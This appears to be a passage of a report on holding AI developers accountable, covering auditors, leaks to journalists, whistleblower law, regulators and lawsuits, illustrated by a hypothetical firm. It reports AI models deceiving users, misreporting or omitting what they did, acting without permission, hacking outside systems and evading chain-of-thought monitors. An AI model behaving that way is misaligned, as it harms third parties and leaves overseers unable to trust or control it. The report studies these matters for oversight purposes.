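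Capture threatens the fourth premise, because an auditor that depends on a developer for work, access or future jobs may come to see problems the developer's way. Gujarat had mandatory audits for years before the experiment, and they were mostly worthless as evidence of whether factories obeyed pollution limits. A law that requires developers to hire auditors but lets them choose and pay them would copy the system that failed. The experiment also shows that the problem can be reduced, and factories with honest auditors polluted less. But the regulator already had clear limits and could punish factories that exceeded them. Honest audits of AI companies would achieve less where no authority could act on them.

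The largest developers can probably afford audits. If each evaluator cost $50,000 a month, a hypothetical but generous figure, Apollo's team of six would cost $1.2 million over four months. That is 0.24 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which California treats a developer as large. Apollo is studying only one kind of risk, so a full audit would cost several times more. Skilled people are harder to find than money: METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but specialists who are auditing one company can't investigate another at the same time. Lawmakers could start with the few largest developers and require full audits less often for models that have changed little.

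Security is the strongest reason for caution, because an auditor's office could become an easier target than the developer's. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk by having evaluators work on their premises, and a law could require the same. Larkfield's auditor could read the test logs on the company's computers and leave with her notes on which tests were missing, without taking a copy of L4 or any answers about pathogens.

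## Journalists and their sources

An auditor who finds that Larkfield left a test off its system card may have to keep the finding confidential, but a journalist can publish it. A leak is only one person's claim until the journalist checks it, asks the company to respond, and publishes it in a form that an agency or a customer can use.

### From the first message to print

Suppose Larkfield's safety researcher writes to a newspaper reporter on Signal, from her own phone. Before she explains anything, they agree that he may use her information but not her name, and that he won't describe her job closely enough for Larkfield to guess who she is. His promise has some legal force. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a man sue two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him.

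The reporter asks the researcher how she knows about the score of 72. She ran the test and can show him the log, but he also wants a second witness who didn't hear about it from her. If each witness would be wrong one time in ten and their knowledge is independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. A second witness adds nothing if both read the same mistaken summary. The biologist who graded the answers never saw the total, but she remembers marking most of them useful, so she is a better second witness than a manager who read the researcher's summary.

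The reporter then describes both tests to outside experts and asks whether the scores of 31 and 72 are comparable, and how much generous grading could have raised the higher one. The experts can also stop him from overstating the result. The log shows that L4 passed the threshold in Larkfield's framework, but not that a novice could use its answers to make a pathogen.

He then sends Larkfield the facts he plans to publish and asks for a reply within two days. The managers repeat their explanation about generous grading. If they can support it with an email from before the release, he will report that the company should have mentioned a disputed result, which is less damning than reporting that it hid a result.

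A request for comment can also expose the source. In 2017 the news site The Intercept gave the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. Investigators could see that someone had printed the original, and their records showed that six people had done so. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer, and she went to prison. Larkfield's reporter would do better to describe the log than to send it, and to leave out any detail that only two or three people know.

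The published article gives both scores, the date of the hidden test and Larkfield's reply, but omits the questions and the method for removing L4's refusals. California's attorney general now knows which log to demand. Other graders may read the article and come forward. Legislators can also cite it, as House Democrats cited The New York Times in their October 2026 letter to Sam Altman. But publication can't make authorities act against the right party. The Wall Street Journal's reporting on Theranos preceded federal action by three months, but Germany's regulator filed a complaint against the reporters who exposed Wirecard.

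### Whether the company may punish the source

In the United States, the researcher would probably have no whistleblower protection for going to a newspaper. Boeing dismissed two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, after they spoke to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists the people an employee may report to, and the media aren't among them. California's laws don't mention the press either, and the trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to reporters, so Larkfield could sue her over the log.

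She would be somewhat safer if she had already told the attorney general, because that report would remain protected. But she would lose if Larkfield proved that it would have dismissed anyone who gave test results to a newspaper.

Federal civil servants have more freedom to talk to reporters. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights. The Court held that only a statute, not an agency's own secrecy rule, could take away his protection. A government scientist who tested L4 might still lack that protection, because a statute forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets.

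The European Union's whistleblower directive does protect some disclosures to the press. Under Article 15, an employee who reasonably believes that she is revealing a breach may go public in either of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, directly or after trying the company's own channel, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
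- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also skip the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation or is unlikely to work, for example because somebody may destroy the evidence or the authority may be colluding with the company.

A Larkfield employee in Dublin could therefore report the card, wait three months and then call a newspaper. If she called at once, she would argue that L4 was already on sale and that nobody could undo the release of a pathogen. Larkfield would reply that a test score doesn't make an attack imminent. She would have a better case for skipping the authority if she had seen a manager order someone to delete the log. The directive also allows for national laws, such as Sweden's, that already protect people who speak to the press.

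### Whether the reporter may publish

A reporter may be free to publish even if the source broke the law. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. Fred Vopper, a radio host, broadcast the tape. The Supreme Court ruled for Vopper six to three because he had played no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast something of public concern.

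The reporter covering Larkfield would meet those conditions if the researcher offered him the log. If he had given her a password or told her which files to copy, he could lose the protection. Larkfield would point out that the Court expressly left open whether the same rule applies to trade secrets, and that two of the six justices in the majority wanted a narrow ruling. The reporter would answer that a score of 72 is a fact about public safety and gives competitors nothing they could use.

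Larkfield would find it even harder to stop the article in advance, because American courts almost never block publication and instead leave companies to sue afterwards. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to bar a website owner from publishing confidential documents that Ford employees had leaked to him, even though Ford could probably have shown that he had violated its trade-secret rights.

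### Whether a court can make the reporter name the source

Under California's shield law, which is in the state constitution and section 1070 of the Evidence Code, a court can't hold a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. The law protected two websites that had published details of an unreleased Apple music device. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court refused to let Apple obtain the sources' identities from the websites or their email provider, even though Apple said the leak had revealed trade secrets.

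The shield law doesn't protect a source's name in every case. If Larkfield sued the newspaper itself, a judge could weigh the need for the name and penalise a refusal to give it by some means other than contempt. A criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can also outweigh the shield. The state law doesn't control a case Larkfield brings in federal court under the federal trade-secrets statute.

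Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to testify before a grand jury, though many federal courts give them limited protection in civil cases. The House passed a shield bill, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but Senator Tom Cotton blocked it that December. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped it from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations. The European Union, by contrast, has restricted such demands on reporters since August 2025. Its European Media Freedom Act allows them only for an overriding public interest, and normally only with a judge's approval in advance.

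None of these laws stops Larkfield from searching its own records for the source. It can check who opened the log and question them, as OpenAI did with its staff in September 2026.

### The Wall Street Journal on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, the company's "most aligned model to date". The newspaper revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in some respects. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It could also proceed without asking permission and use outside tools when doing so was unsafe, according to Digital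 Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

In the newspaper's story, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, since the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. The company plans to find the cause and keep using the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

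An executive's on-the-record account is much stronger evidence that events happened than an anonymous leak, but it also lets the company influence what readers learn. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse in two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the published report didn't identify them. Without the names or scores, outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. Other outlets' coverage doesn't help, because it mostly repeats the same interview.

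OpenAI's later disclosures make Jain's account more plausible. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November system card for those two models, both of which OpenAI released. In the card, OpenAI reported that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Neither the card nor the newspaper's story is evidence of misrepresentation. OpenAI held back a model that fell short in its tests, whereas Larkfield released one and hid the result.

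### The Information on Astra's reasoning

The Information, a subscription news site, had published a more contested story on September 1, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. It was about recurrent depth, a design OpenAI had used in GPT-6 Astra. A language model normally passes information forward through its layers and then produces a token, or piece of a word. With recurrent depth, it sends information back through some of the layers before producing the token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. But a model that does more work between tokens may write down less of its reasoning, which leaves less for people and monitoring software to read.

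On the same day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for the model. It didn't mention the design or any loss of readable reasoning, so a reader could have concluded that monitoring was getting stronger. OpenAI corrected that impression two days later, when it released the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, was less likely to write down incriminating information, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. OpenAI had already promised to publish safety details at launch, so the leak probably didn't force this admission. The Information added a possible cause, which OpenAI left out of its overview.

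Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* notes that his complaint didn't include a denial that OpenAI had used recurrent depth. Kahn's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Korbak, before OpenAI dismissed him, likewise attributed the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes".

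The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka thought the reporter might have misunderstood the method. He said that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model with ordinary layers could also need to write less. A technical check before publication should catch this kind of objection. The objection weakens the claim that recurrent depth hides reasoning, but not the more careful claim that recurrent depth can reduce how much a model needs to write.

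Later research gave each side some support. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which Korbak had worked on before his dismissal, reported that some design changes make a model better at reasoning without writing anything down. Making the underlying model better at predicting text has the same effect, which fits OpenAI's explanation. The Information was therefore right to treat the design as a safety question, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how much of Astra's decline the design caused.

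Many of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. A story like this can serve the public even when the company hasn't misrepresented anything, because it lets outsiders object before a practice spreads. It can also harm people who had nothing to do with the story. Understanding AI mentions rumours inside OpenAI that the source was Korbak and the two colleagues who were dismissed with him, but they deny this.

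### What reporters and publishers stand to gain or lose

Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who exposed corporate frauds tended to have better careers afterwards. A big story also brings subscribers. Reporters therefore have reason to spend months investigating a hidden test, but also to choose the most alarming reading of an ambiguous one. "AI company hid bioweapon result" will attract more readers than "AI company omitted a disputed test from its safety report", although the second is closer to what the reporter could prove about Larkfield.

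Reporters who cover AI companies also want interviews, early looks at new models and invitations to briefings, and a company can withdraw all of these. A reporter who depends on them may soften a story or accept the company's explanation too easily, though a reporter with no access may miss a good explanation. An editor can reduce the problem by assigning an investigation to someone who doesn't regularly cover the company.

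Many publishers now also have money at stake. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. The newspaper reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media announced a deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Vox exposed the company's exit agreements. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. These ties aren't evidence that anyone changed a story, and The Wall Street Journal still published the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. But readers can't see stories that editors chose not to pursue, so publishers should at least disclose the relationship beside each article about the company.

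Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend against. The American magazine Mother Jones won a defamation case brought by a political donor in 2015, but said that it and its insurer had spent at least $2.5 million on the defence. A small publication might drop the Larkfield story because of that risk, while a large one could afford to defend it in court. California's rules on early dismissal and legal fees reduce this difference.

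The source may be the hardest risk to manage. Larkfield's researcher could hand over the log without the emails in which a colleague disputed the grading, or she may never have seen them. She might own shares in a competitor or want to win an argument with her manager. None of this would make the log false, but the reporter has reason to ask for the whole email thread and interview the colleague. If he learns after publication that the graders did make a mistake, he needs to correct the article as prominently as he published the figure of 72.

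## How regulators receive and act on reports

Several authorities can make Larkfield hand over the test log, which a newspaper can't do even though it can publish the company's score of 72. The researcher has to choose among these authorities before she knows how any of them will respond.

### Who can receive a report and what each can demand

| Recipient | Reports it takes | What it can compel | What it can do next |
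|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Only the reports that SB 53 already requires from developers | Pass reports to other authorities |
| California's attorney general | Violations of state law and catastrophic risks | Documents and testimony | Sue for penalties and court orders |
| SEC | Violations of securities law | Documents and testimony, once it opens a formal investigation | Sue or settle |
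| FTC (Federal Trade Commission) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Documents, written answers and testimony | Order a company to stop, or sue |
| European AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act | Documents, information and access to a model | Seek fines or restrictions on a model |
| Congress | Anything | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena | Hold hearings and pass laws |

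Both developers and members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Large developers must also send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. SB 53 exempts these reports and summaries from California's public records law, along with reports that covered employees make to the attorney general, so Larkfield couldn't obtain the researcher's report with a records request.

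The FTC's weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order and then catch the company violating it.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, runs an online whistleblower tool. People can use it to send documents in any official EU language without giving their names, then answer the office's questions through a secure mailbox. The mailbox is useful because officials will rarely be able to verify a technical report from the first message alone.

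In Congress, only a committee can compel an answer, and the majority party controls the committees. The House Democrats who wrote to Sam Altman in October 2026 about the dismissed researchers were in the minority, so OpenAI could legally have ignored their letter.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Kodama and Chen set out the deadlines for developers' own reports. Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the failure is. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident.

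Companies that sign the European code of practice report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to send a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They must then send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it.

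None of these deadlines would apply to the score of 72. The test injured nobody, and L4 didn't deceive Larkfield to escape its controls, so the result isn't an incident.

SB 53's reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that notices at once. The delay before discovery can be hard for outsiders to measure. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI's models obtained data that wasn't public. The BBC and The New York Times covered the intrusion on September 23, 12 to 16 weeks after it happened.

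OpenAI may not have known for all of that time. California alleges that OpenAI and others identified this kind of intrusion after the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on July 13. If that is right, and if OpenAI had told the Australian government by September 23, it kept the information to itself for at most about ten weeks, and possibly for only a few days. News reports of California's lawsuit don't give the date when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents or the date when it told Australia, and a fair judgement of the company's conduct depends on both. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the organisations affected.

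SB 53 might not have required a report in any case. It counts access to private data as a critical safety incident only in narrow circumstances, such as when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers also send reports under the act to California, not to the government whose computers the agent entered. OpenAI has since promised to go further than the act requires. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the company published a framework on September 16 that favours disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain".

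### Where a report about L4 would go, and where it could stall

The researcher's best choice is the attorney general, who can enforce SB 53's ban on false statements. Section 1107.1, which protects reports of catastrophic risk, doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, though that office may seem the natural place for a report about a pathogen. If she wrote only to that office, she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires her to have reported a violation of the law. The office could forward her report to the attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

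Her report could then stall for several reasons. The official who opens it may never have read a safety framework, and may not see why it matters that one model has two scores. The office might have no biologist to assess Larkfield's complaint about generous grading. Its limited staff will also have to handle complaints from people whom a company has already harmed.

If the office does send a subpoena, Larkfield can argue about its scope, send documents that are already public, or redact the rest. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that takes time. The researcher can help a great deal by telling the office which records to request. Larkfield would find it much harder to evade a demand for the log of one biology test, run three weeks before the release, than a demand for everything it knows about L4's dangers, which would invite months of negotiation.

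Finally, the state's lawyers have to decide whether a case against Larkfield is worth bringing, given that the company will argue it acted in good faith and the penalty may be only $1 million.

The SEC may also set the report aside if no investor was misled, and the FTC may do so if the claim wouldn't matter to consumers. If the researcher worked in Europe, the AI Office could demand the test results directly, and Larkfield would risk a much larger fine than California's if its answer were false or incomplete. But regulators don't always use their legal powers, as the SEC's handling of Madoff and the German regulator's handling of Wirecard showed.

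### How an inspection can expose the person who reported

Acting on a report can also harm the person who made it. If officials come to Larkfield and ask about L4's biology tests, managers will conclude that someone on a small team has talked.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game between a regulator, a manager who may be breaking the rules, and an employee who knows whether the manager is. The manager can threaten in advance to punish the employee if an inspection comes. If the regulator inspects only when someone reports, the manager can infer from an inspection that the employee reported, and carry out the threat. The employee foresees this and keeps quiet, so the regulator receives no reports and may think that all is well.

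The economists propose making inspections less informative by inspecting some teams that nobody has reported and leaving some reports without an inspection. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 teams, 20 of which include someone who has reported a problem, and it inspects half of those 20. If it inspects no other teams, each of the ten inspections proves that someone on that team reported.

Now suppose the regulator also inspects 10 percent of the 80 teams without a reporter. That adds eight inspections, so ten of the 18 inspected teams contain a reporter:

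*chance that an inspected team contains a reporter = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56*

The cost is eight more inspections for every 100 teams, an increase of 80 percent. If each inspection cost $50,000, a hypothetical figure, the regulator would spend an extra $400,000. Reducing the probability further costs more:

| Share of other teams inspected | Chance that an inspected team contains a reporter | Extra inspections per 100 teams |
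|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 56% | 8 |
| 25% | 33% | 20 |
| 50% | 20% | 40 |

In the last row an inspection tells the manager nothing, since 20 percent of all teams contain a reporter anyway.

A 56 percent chance that the report came from the team still gives Larkfield's researcher some protection. A manager who punishes the whole team on that basis will be wrong nearly half the time, and losing good engineers for nothing is expensive. The manager also has to guess which team member reported. If five people are equally likely suspects and only one person reported, the chance that it was any given one of them is about 11 percent, compared with 20 percent if the manager were certain the report came from the team.

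Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that a regulator should first protect employees well enough that they complain, and then increase both the inspections prompted by complaints and those that are not, so that each visit reveals no more than before about whether an employee complained. Some of the extra visits will also find problems that nobody had reported.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so no manager could be sure that a recorded complaint was real. Reports of physical harassment almost quadrupled. The result suggests that fear of being identified had kept many of these workers silent, though answering a phone survey is a smaller step than reporting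 an employer to the state.

This method is harder to use in frontier AI because there are only a few developers. A regulator would do better to choose tests at random than to choose companies at random, for example by asking every large developer each year for the full records of several tests. It would also need to ask for the same kinds of records on every visit. If officials inspected all 18 teams but asked only Larkfield's for a log of L4 with its refusals removed, the eight extra inspections wouldn't protect anyone. SB 53 doesn't set up routine inspections, so California's legislature would probably have to add them.

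### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Mint describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges misleading statements as well as unsafe conduct.

The state alleges that OpenAI acted unsafely by removing safeguards from experimental models and continuing to test them despite evidence that its controls couldn't contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented its safety practices by repeatedly assuring the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, these assurances were "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public", and the company was breaking its own internal policies.

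OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). It also replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. That may be a fair point about agents that escape their tests, but it doesn't answer the allegation about OpenAI's own assurances. No court has ruled on either allegation.

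According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This could help OpenAI, because it makes it less likely that the company knew its assurances were false during the attack. It could also help the complainant, because it is hard to reconcile with a claim of constant oversight.

The state brought its two claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The older laws suit this case in some ways. The Unfair Competition Law covers statements about any subject, whereas SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk and safety frameworks. Courts applying it ask whether the public was likely to be deceived, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

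The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, so the allegation about misleading statements could bring far larger penalties than the one about the tests. International Business Times UK points out that not all of the 80 cases were attacks on outsiders, and OpenAI says it has found no other case as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

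That attack prompted the investigation, which Bonta announced in September. His office served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Seven weeks later the state complained that OpenAI had supplied only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI could have given several briefings and still withheld the documents.

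The state can also get evidence through a lawsuit. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before much of that evidence became public. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which should make it harder for evidence to disappear.

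Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An employee who knows where OpenAI recorded a particular incident could save the state months of argument over its subpoenas.

Critics can also sue under the same law themselves. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits relied on it when they sued five developers in November. But unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and it can't collect civil penalties.

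### The federal, congressional and European inquiries

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On October 14 the agency sent both companies subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. With both, its lawyers could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The same source said the agency planned to seek testimony from top executives.

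It isn't clear what started the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that it had been under way for months when the New York Post revealed it. The agency hasn't said whether it has found any violation.

Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If the state can prove that, it will have evidence that managers knew of dangers they didn't disclose. OpenAI has defended ChatGPT by pointing to its built-in protections for children.

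Nothing public indicates that a confidential report from an employee prompted the California or FTC investigation. Employees may still have made such reports, because an agency that wanted to protect a source would have good reason to cite a public incident instead.

The SEC has shown more interest in developers' finances than in their safety claims. In an interview with Reuters on October 30, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was watching what AI companies tell investors. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) links his remarks to investors' worries about a possible AI bubble and circular deals, in which a company invests in a developer that then spends the money on the investor's services. These concerns go beyond the SEC's AI-washing cases but are still financial. Larkfield's researcher would therefore have to explain to the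 SEC how the missing 72 affected the company's value, because its staff may not work that out from a report about pathogens.

Employees have had a more visible influence on Congress. Their warnings about rushed safety tests prompted the senators' letter to OpenAI in 2024, and the dismissal of three safety researchers prompted the House Democrats' letter in 2026. Both letters were requests, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats' plans include overseeing how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to assess the causes of incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus can't compel evidence, so it will depend on what companies and employees volunteer.

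The AI Act doesn't require the European Commission to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may not learn of one unless it leads to a penalty. The Commission has acted more openly under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 it used that law to order X to preserve internal documents about xAI's chatbot Grok, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. In that case, the evidence of harm was already publicly visible on the platform.
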